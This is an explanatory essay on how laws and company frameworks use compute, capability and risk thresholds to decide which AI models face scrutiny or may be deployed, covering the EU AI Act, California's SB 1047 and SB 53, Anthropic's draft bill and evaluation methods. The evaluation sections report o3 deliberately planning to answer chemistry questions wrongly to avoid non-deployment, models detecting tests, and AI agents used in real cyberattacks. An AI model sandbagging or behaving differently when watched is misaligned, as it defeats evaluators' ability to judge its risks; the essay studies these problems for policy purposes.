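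Loss on raw text automatically reflects some of the benefit of better methods, and developers can track it during training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but warned that loss, which leaves out reinforcement learning, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

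Regulators can combine filters, as Transformer suggests. Versions of California's vetoed 2024 bill covered models above a certain compute or cost, as well as models with similar capabilities. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", but the invented example shows why it can work well. Suppose a benchmark costs $10,000 per model and developers run it on all 960 models below the threshold. The benchmark flags ten, including the dangerous one. Evaluators then test these ten and the 40 models above the threshold, and find all six dangerous models. This costs about $60 million in total, compared with $150 million for lowering the threshold tenfold.

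The saving depends on the benchmark identifying the dangerous model, which a developer with something to hide could try to prevent. The benchmark is also run only after training, so any precautions during training would still have to be based on compute or planned spending.

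## How laws narrow a compute line or let a harmless model out

Any compute threshold will catch some harmless models, and legislators have dealt with them in different ways. The European Union lets a developer argue that a particular model is harmless. Early versions of a California bill let developers decide this for themselves, with penalties for lying. The state laws that followed don't exempt harmless models, but their heavier duties apply only to large companies and consist mostly of disclosure.

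### The European presumption

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before training, so the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is rebuttable. The European Commission has to establish only the compute figure, and the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) then has to show that the model doesn't belong in the class.

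Under Article 52, a company that plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. The obligation will often arise before training starts.

With its notification, the company may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The article sets no deadline for this decision.

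Article 52 does not suspend the company's duties while it waits. It must still test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that wants its model removed from the class therefore still pays for much of the testing, though it would need many of the same results to support its arguments.

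A company that succeeds escapes only the systemic-risk duties. Like other providers of general-purpose models, it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless it qualifies for an open-source exemption, it must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it.

The Commission can also designate a risky model that the threshold misses, after considering its size, training data, benchmark scores and number of users, among other things. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. Article 52 doesn't give the same right to a provider whose model exceeded the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected, but that provider could still challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

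### What the provider has to prove

The crux is what a company must show to leave the class. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from an American think tank, describes it as showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. That follows from the definition of high-impact capabilities. But Article 52 asks whether the model poses systemic risks, and the two questions can have different answers:

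| Model above 10^25 FLOP | Is it behind the most advanced models? | Does it lack dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| One like Llama 3.1 405B, released today | Yes | Probably, but its tests were limited |
| One like Claude Opus 4, released today | Yes | Uncertain, since Anthropic could not rule them out in biology |
| A frontier model trained without hazardous biology | No | Perhaps in biology, but not necessarily in hacking |

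If falling behind the frontier were enough to take a model out of the systemic-risk class, a model like Claude Opus 4 could leave because other models had improved, although it would be no safer than in 2025. A threshold set relative to the largest training run has the same fault. If providers must instead show that a model poses no systemic risk, they need good evidence even for a mediocre model.

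The Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU's code of practice covers four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider would have to deal with all four. For the third model in the table, removing hazardous biology from the training data would address only part of the first. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that removing hacking ability from a good programming model is much harder.

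The provider's task is even harder if it notifies the Commission before training, because under the Act it is expected to submit its arguments with the notification, when it has no finished model to test. It can describe the planned data and design or forecast the model's benchmark scores, but forecasts are less reliable when the training method is new.

There is no well-known case of a provider winning such an argument. That is weak evidence about how strict the Commission is, because a success could easily go unnoticed. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model that left the class would just be missing from it. Few companies have much reason to try, either. A leading developer with several models above the threshold needs a testing programme anyway, and it would be awkward to tell a regulator that a new model is inferior while telling customers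 the opposite. The best candidates are probably companies with one large model for their own use, such as Saudi Aramco with Metabrain, if it offered the model in the EU.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself. Raising it would help every developer whose model falls below the new line, whereas a rebuttal helps only the developer who makes it. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the original Act.

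### The exemption in SB 1047

Early versions of California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and others expected to perform about as well. Developers of covered models had heavy duties, including maintaining the ability to shut the model down completely, but they could avoid most of these duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption".

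To claim the exemption, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability counted as hazardous if it made certain harms significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to include a safety margin and account for what other people might add to the model after training.

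A developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing the planned model with one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had an exemption. The planned model had to be weaker on every relevant benchmark and no more capable in general. Otherwise, the developer could train the model under the bill's precautions, test it and claim the exemption afterwards. In both cases, the developer decided that the model qualified and certified this to a new state agency under penalty of perjury.

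The comparison took little work, and it suited developers whose models were well behind the most capable ones. But each exempt model could become the basis for the next exemption, so if the first developer had overlooked a dangerous ability, others could have relied on the same mistake. A model can also score lower on general benchmarks and still be better at hacking.

Startup founders and investors objected strongly to the perjury clause, and some exaggerated its reach by warning that an honest mistake could put a developer in prison. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, and the bill protected developers who made good-faith errors and reported them promptly. But the clause could still have deterred a careful engineer from signing, since the statement was about what a model could not do.

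The more serious objection was that developers of open models could hardly ever meet the test. Once anyone can download a model, the developer has to consider every sort of fine-tuning and software that others might add. Reasoning training, for example, can change a model a lot with a small amount of extra compute. Supporters could reply that the bill required only a reasonable judgement, not certainty. But reasonable experts disagreed about how much to allow for future improvements, and a developer would not have known in advance whose view a court would accept.

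Wiener's amendments removed the exemption in the summer of 2024, most likely because other changes had made it less necessary. The bill now covered a large model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million, which spared smaller developers without requiring them to prove anything. The bill also moved towards a duty to take reasonable care against serious harm, which is easier to meet when a model is weak. A later draft by the California Legislature would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

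### What an exit does to the error rates

Exempting harmless models risks exempting dangerous ones too. In the previous section's invented example, 40 models were above the threshold, five of them dangerous, and one dangerous model was below it. Suppose every developer above the threshold asks for an exemption, and the regulator decides using an evaluation that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. About 33 of the 35 harmless models are exempted, and so is one dangerous model. Now suppose developers decide for themselves. If they judge the harmless models as well as the regulator did, but two of the five developers with dangerous models are too optimistic, about 33 harmless models and two dangerous ones are exempted.

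| | No exit | Regulator decides | Developers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models still covered | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless models still covered | 35 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Precision | 12.5% | About 70% | About 63% |
| Recall | 83% | 67% | 50% |

Either exit exempts nearly all the harmless models that the threshold catches, but it also exempts dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if the duties amount to a ban, but hardly if they only require publishing a document.

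The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Meta's tests of Llama 3.1 405B found no dangerous capability but could have missed one. Under the European rule, that uncertainty counts against the provider, so the model would stay covered unless Meta had a better argument. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, the model would be exempt on the same evidence.

### California's conditions

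SB 53 narrows its scope by adding conditions to its compute threshold, but it has no exemption for a model that turns out to be harmless. Its text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A weather model meets none of these conditions, however much compute its developer uses.

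The word "designed" makes California's definition slightly narrower than the European one, which depends on the generality a model displays. A transcription model that unexpectedly learned to answer questions could count as general-purpose in Europe but stay outside California's law, because its developer designed it only to transcribe.

A further condition concerns the company. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue from companies under common control, is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties:

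| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
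| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts include the release date, the languages a model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They would fit on a page, and a developer that already publishes a system card can include them in it. A startup that trained a harmless model with more than 10^26 FLOP would spend almost nothing on this report compared with what it spent on training.

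A large developer has many more duties, but they still depend partly on what its assessments find. It sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them and applies safeguards based on the result. If a large model falls well short of the thresholds, the developer can report that and may need no special safeguards. The law still covers the model, but the developer avoids most of the expensive consequences. The law doesn't require the state's permission before release.

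Under this arrangement, false alarms put little burden on developers, but the law relies heavily on each developer's own judgement. A company could set its thresholds too high or test too little and still comply, provided it followed its framework and made no misleading statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million, only 0.2% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a company as a large developer.

The lack of an exit for harmless models also makes sense if the law's purpose is to collect evidence. Ziosi (2026) explains in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to generate information about AI risks for future policy, by having companies disclose what they do and enabling government bodies to check it. For that purpose, a test showing that a large model lacks a capability is as useful as one showing that the model has it. The revenue condition works against this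 aim, because a startup with a very capable model but too little revenue has no duty under SB 53 to publish a risk assessment, so the state may learn little about how dangerous the model is.

An earlier version of the law was broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments meant to satisfy opponents raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology now only recommends changes, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. This protects developers from sudden changes in scope but makes an outdated threshold slower to fix.

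The California Legislature knew the threshold would miss some models. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. For now, it encourages developers to report critical incidents involving smaller foundation models but doesn't require them to.

### New York and Illinois

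New York and Illinois have largely followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally applied only where the compute had cost at least $100 million, but it also covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would buy twice that once the price of computation halves. The cost condition would therefore have raised the effective threshold over time and spared more developers. Covering distilled models would have addressed a gap, since a small model can owe much of its ability to a large teacher. The amendments made New York's law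 more consistent with other states' laws, but removed one safeguard against covering harmless models and another against missing dangerous ones.

Because the three state laws are consistent, developers can prepare similar documents for each, but the laws also have the same gaps. For example, an efficiently trained model just below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model under any of them.

### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

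In 2026, companies and officials proposed different ways of redrawing the line. In its June framework for federal and other legislation, Anthropic (2026) proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. The rules would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company acknowledged that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

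The framework also places fewer requirements on harmless large models than its low compute threshold suggests. A covered developer would have to publish a system card only for a model that was materially more capable than its previous ones in a listed area of risk, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The developer could therefore release a large model without a new system card if the model was no better at biology or hacking. The developer would still have to publish a general risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models.

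In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post excerpted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

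Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the training compute of leading models, and that rich laboratories could afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals.

The hundredfold gap is about right for the largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's. But it overstates the distance to the most capable models, since some frontier Claude models were within a factor of ten of Anthropic's proposed threshold or even below it. The argument for 10^25 is that developers may already be able to train dangerous models with that little compute, and the size of the largest run doesn't show otherwise.

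Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computation gets cheaper. But if the bill keeps the framework's financial conditions, it would not cover startups because of their compute alone. At Heim and Koessler's price, a company could pay for more than 100 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year without meeting the $1 billion condition, and it would remain exempt if its AI revenue also stayed below $500 million.

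Sacks's warning is therefore strongest as a claim about what will happen "eventually." A successful software company that trains its own models could pass $500 million in AI revenue without being near the frontier. It would then have to pay for independent evaluations of models that might well be harmless. The framework adjusts its dollar figures for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. It also calls for a yearly review of which developers are covered, and the agency could use that review to fix the problem.

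Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that are expensive for its competitors, and Sacks has one in the success of startups. Neither interest shows who is right. On this point, Anthropic's proposal is also costly to Anthropic, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would leave out most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to prove this in federal court. This reverses the European burden of proof, though blocking a model is a more drastic measure. A bill can combine a low compute threshold with weak powers over the models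 it catches, so critics who look at only one of the two can reach opposite conclusions about how strict it is.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. He objected that the draft had no standards or licensing for the independent evaluators and would make it much harder to block models. The lack of standards also affects harmless models, because a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability means little if the developer can choose the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic admitted that the wording of its draft's provisions on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite them.

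### OpenAI's request and the call for a moving definition

In August, Constantin reports, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened so that it covers frontier models during training and evaluation and requires developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The request did not concern the law's compute threshold. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would therefore be covered even if nobody was hurt, provided the model was above the compute threshold.

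The Center for Data Innovation wants to replace the fixed threshold with a definition of frontier models based on capabilities relevant to the risks. It argues that Congress should have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop this definition and update it regularly. The definition would exclude large but harmless models and include small but dangerous ones.

But the think tank also wants the definition to cover relatively few models, which works only while few models have a dangerous capability. Once many do, a regulator has to choose between keeping the category small and covering every model that poses the risk. The article treats the forecast of over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 as a sign that the threshold will cover too many models. It could equally mean that many developers will have powerful models by then, and a regulator can't tell which is true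 from the number of models alone.

If a law defines the models it covers by their capabilities, developers can't know before training whether it will apply. Compute might therefore have to remain the initial filter, with a model's capabilities then determining whether it keeps the heavier duties. The European rebuttal process already works roughly this way, although the provider has to start it and bears the risk of losing.

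### California's next revision

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would take California well beyond disclosure requirements. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power that LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a kill switch.

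These proposals would raise the cost of a false alarm, because a developer that now publishes a report about a harmless large model might have to pay for independent tests at several stages. If "all AI companies" is read literally, the baseline standards would also apply below the compute threshold, to thousands of models that nobody expects to be dangerous. The burden on those models' developers would then depend largely on whether a weak model could meet the standards cheaply, for instance by passing a short screening test.

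Two recently signed laws may help with that. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither exempts harmless models from SB 53, but a legislature that wanted to add an exemption would no longer have to rely on developers to certify their own models, as SB 1047's early versions did.

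The California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an earlier deadline, 1 January 2027, for the first recommendations on whether to change the definition of a frontier model, including its compute threshold. The law requires the department to keep that definition at the frontier of AI development and to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can check it. Those three considerations favour compute. The evidence about efficient Claude models and disappointing large ones favours also considering capability, and the department will have to decide how much simplicity to give up to do so.

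## What should decide whether a model is deployed

California's Department of Technology only has to recommend which models the law should cover. None of the compute thresholds in force determines whether a developer may release a covered model.

### Three kinds of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, divide the work among three kinds of threshold. The examples in the first two rows resemble real rules, and the number in the third is invented:

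| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10^26 FLOP | Select models for scrutiny and early precautions |
| Capability | What the model can do | Significant help for a novice making a biological weapon | Trigger safeguards |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | At most a 0.5-point rise in the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe | State how much expected harm is acceptable |

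Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a one in 10,000 chance a year of dying because of it, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is. A compute limit on deployment would also leave developers no way to bring a finished model under the limit, because the compute used to train it cannot be reduced. If a model exceeds a capability threshold instead, the developer can add safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

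In principle a risk threshold would be the best basis for the decision. But estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups seriously attempt a biological attack each year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 1%, and the regulator will accept 1.5%. If all ten groups can use a model, it may raise each group's chance to 0.15% at most, a 1.5-fold increase. If safeguards stop eight of the ten from getting help, the other two could have a 0.35% chance each:

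8 × 0.1% + 2 × 0.35% = 1.5%

With those safeguards, the developer could release a model that gives 3.5-fold help without exceeding the same limit on risk.

Nobody knows the real number of groups or their chances, so Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that may deploy a model only if its risk estimate is low has an incentive to produce a low one. But ignoring likelihood can make capability thresholds too strict. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was.

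### The inability argument

A developer can release a model without special safeguards if it can show that the model is too weak to cause the harm in question. This inability argument has five steps. Here they are for an attack on a hospital network:

1. Name the harm. Attackers shut down a large hospital group's computers for weeks.
2. Find the capability it requires. The model would have to get into a defended network, move through it and disable the important systems.
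3. Choose tests easier than the real task. Evaluators build a smaller network with known flaws and no defenders.
4. Draw out the model's best performance. They switch off its refusals, give it good tools and many attempts, and fine-tune it for the task if necessary.
5. Leave a margin for later improvements. The model should fail by so much that better tools or a little more training would not make up the difference.

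A model that fails a test easier than a real attack can't carry out the real attack, provided that the test measured its full ability and nobody later gives it better tools or other help. A model that passes might still fail in a real attack, such as one on a hospital, so a pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but it is a reason for harder tests or safeguards.

### How each step can fail

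A developer that has identified the right harm can still test for the wrong capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' hacking thresholds. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model could fail on every simulated network and still meet the threshold by automating the discovery and exploitation of such flaws.

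A model can be useful to attackers even if it can't carry out a whole attack alone. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Jackson and colleagues recount that by November Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A test of whether a model can complete an attack without human help could clear a model that is already useful to such attackers.

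The easier test also has to be easier in every way that matters. A simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than a hospital's, but the simulation may not allow shortcuts that a real attacker would take, such as asking an employee for a password.

Weak elicitation makes a capable model look incapable. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but in 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic admitted in a 2024 review, reproduced on its page of safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or picking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. METR's hurried test of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 was a milder case of weak elicitation.

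A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research described an experiment in which o3 read in a document that a model too good at chemistry would not be deployed. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some of the chemistry questions wrong. The researchers had built the situation to provoke this, so it doesn't show that o3 underperformed on real safety tests. But every capability threshold creates the same incentive. Evaluators can partly guard against deliberate failure by fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, which trains it to succeed even if it would not otherwise have tried.

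A related problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. This matters most for tests of behaviour, since a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. In March, METR (2026) raised this as a weakness in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The margin can turn out to be too small. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in training compute, but the company conceded in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin and that it couldn't predict such a margin confidently. Davidson and colleagues estimate that later enhancements can be worth up to a 20-fold increase, so even a true sixfold margin might not have been enough. Tools added after release can also use up the margin, as ChatGPT agent's literature searches suggest.

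Finally, tests become saturated, which means that models do too well on them for the scores to show any limit. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence such as the trend in earlier models and some poor choices that Mythos 5 made in an open-ended research task. That judgement is reasonable, but METR could no longer make an inability argument based on a failed test.

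Anthropic had already run into the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether the model could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

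Harder tests help, but not for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of software task that public models can complete half the time now reaches 27 hours of skilled human work, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. For GPT-4.5 it was about 30 minutes. If a dangerous project required four times the current length, new models would reach it after two doublings:

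3.6 months × log2(4) ≈ 7 months

A developer whose model passes by a factor of four this year can't assume that next year's model will pass too, even if it is trained with the same amount of compute.

### When Anthropic could not rule the capability out

Claude Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model for which the company could not, in practice, rely on the inability argument. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to be deployed if it was "sufficiently far away" from the company's capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put stronger safeguards in place, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

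Opus 4 did not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. The trial didn't settle the question, because making a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

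Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, which it described as a precaution. The safeguards included separate models, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts and answers, and better protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, because it could still rule out the capability in that model. The decision did not depend on whether Opus 4 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which outsiders still don't know.

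This was a sensible way to treat an inconclusive result, but it made safety depend on the safeguards working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not run the new classifiers on its contractors' chats until April 2026, eleven months after first deploying them. Most of those chats were presumably harmless. Still, a model that lacks a dangerous capability stays safe even when its filters are off, and Anthropic could not be sure that Opus 4 lacked it.

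### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

The inability argument also matters for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that Anthropic may underestimate these capabilities and how often models recognise tests, and that the capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

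Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

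A heading in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. The two findings are compatible, because evaluators can be fairly sure that a model is too weak to carry out a plan without knowing whether it would attempt one. The review was also relatively light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

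If risk is low only because models are weak, it stays low only while they remain weak. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had far more access to internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

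The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for this change. It lets a developer's first case against sabotage by AI systems "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for developers to add monitoring, limits on what the models can access, and evidence about whether they tend to deceive or sabotage. METR's October review suggests that these measures are not yet strong enough to replace arguments based on limited capability.

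### How companies choose which models to test

Compute used to have a formal role in the companies' own rules. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test a model at every doubling of effective compute during training, and Anthropic planned to do so at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase in 2024. Later versions of all three frameworks select models mainly by capability:

| Framework | Models covered | What a negative result permits |
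|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All public models, and internal ones with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Release without the extra safeguards for that danger |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Frontier models due for release, and other systems that may be substantially more capable | Release without the safeguards for High capability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Frontier models, which the company checks for early warning signs | Release without the safeguards for a "critical capability level" |

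None of them uses a fixed compute figure as a trigger. Compute still matters indirectly, because a company expects a larger training run to produce a more capable model and has to comply with laws that do set compute thresholds.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than for each model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. A very large model that was no better than its predecessors would not need this analysis. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, and the report must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A negative test result therefore makes a release easier to justify but doesn't guarantee approval.

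The frameworks depend on their thresholds, and several of those are too vague to be very useful. Google's first threshold for hacking is help "sufficient" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which two honest evaluators could interpret very differently. The start-up Magic has a threshold that is easier to check, which is met when a malicious expert can use the model to discover new flaws at a tenth of the previous cost. Jackson and colleagues complain that many thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks.

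Anthropic's table of thresholds has two rows for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems and one for automated research, but none specifically for hacking. Anthropic went further than these written thresholds required when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. Amodei counts the delay in releasing Mythos among the safety measures that cost the company most.

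### Three invented models

A developer can use the same procedure for very different models. It first asks which catastrophic harms the model could contribute to, given its outputs and training, and then tests for the capabilities those harms require, with refusals switched off. It then decides separately about internal use, hosted access (where customers use the model on the developer's computers) and open weights. The developer can end internal use immediately and can filter or withdraw hosted access, but it can't recall published weights.

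The developer also writes down what would reopen each decision. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits, whose findings should list the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Here are three invented models:

| | Video generator | General assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
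| Test results | No usable instructions | No dangerous capability found | Strong at hacking |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes, with logging | Isolated and monitored |
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes, with monitoring | Vetted defenders first |
| Open weights | No objection on grounds of catastrophic risk | Not yet | No |

Evaluators ask the video generator for footage of dangerous laboratory work, and specialists check whether anyone could learn a working method from the result. They also look for facts in any speech or on-screen text, and connect the model to a simulated robot to see how well the model can plan. If the footage is convincing but wrong, and the robot can only move boxes, the developer can use the model internally and offer it to customers, even though it used more compute than either of the other two models.

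Even if the developer expects no catastrophic risk from the model, it might keep the weights private to limit fraud and sexual deepfakes. A hosted service can refuse to animate a real person's face, but anyone with the weights can remove that restriction. The developer would reassess catastrophic risk if it trained the model on laboratory footage, added fluent speech or let the model control laboratory equipment.

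**The general assistant.** Evaluators test it in biology, hacking and autonomy with web search, a place to run code and its best reasoning settings. They also run a trial to see whether novices do better with it than with the internet alone. It falls well short everywhere. How reassuring that is depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose the evaluators began with a 10% chance that it had a dangerous biological capability, and that their tests detect 80% of such models and wrongly flag 5% of others. After a clean result, the remaining chance is:

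(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

If weak elicitation cut the tests' detection rate to 40%, the figure would be 6.6%, almost three times as high, though the results would look just as clean.

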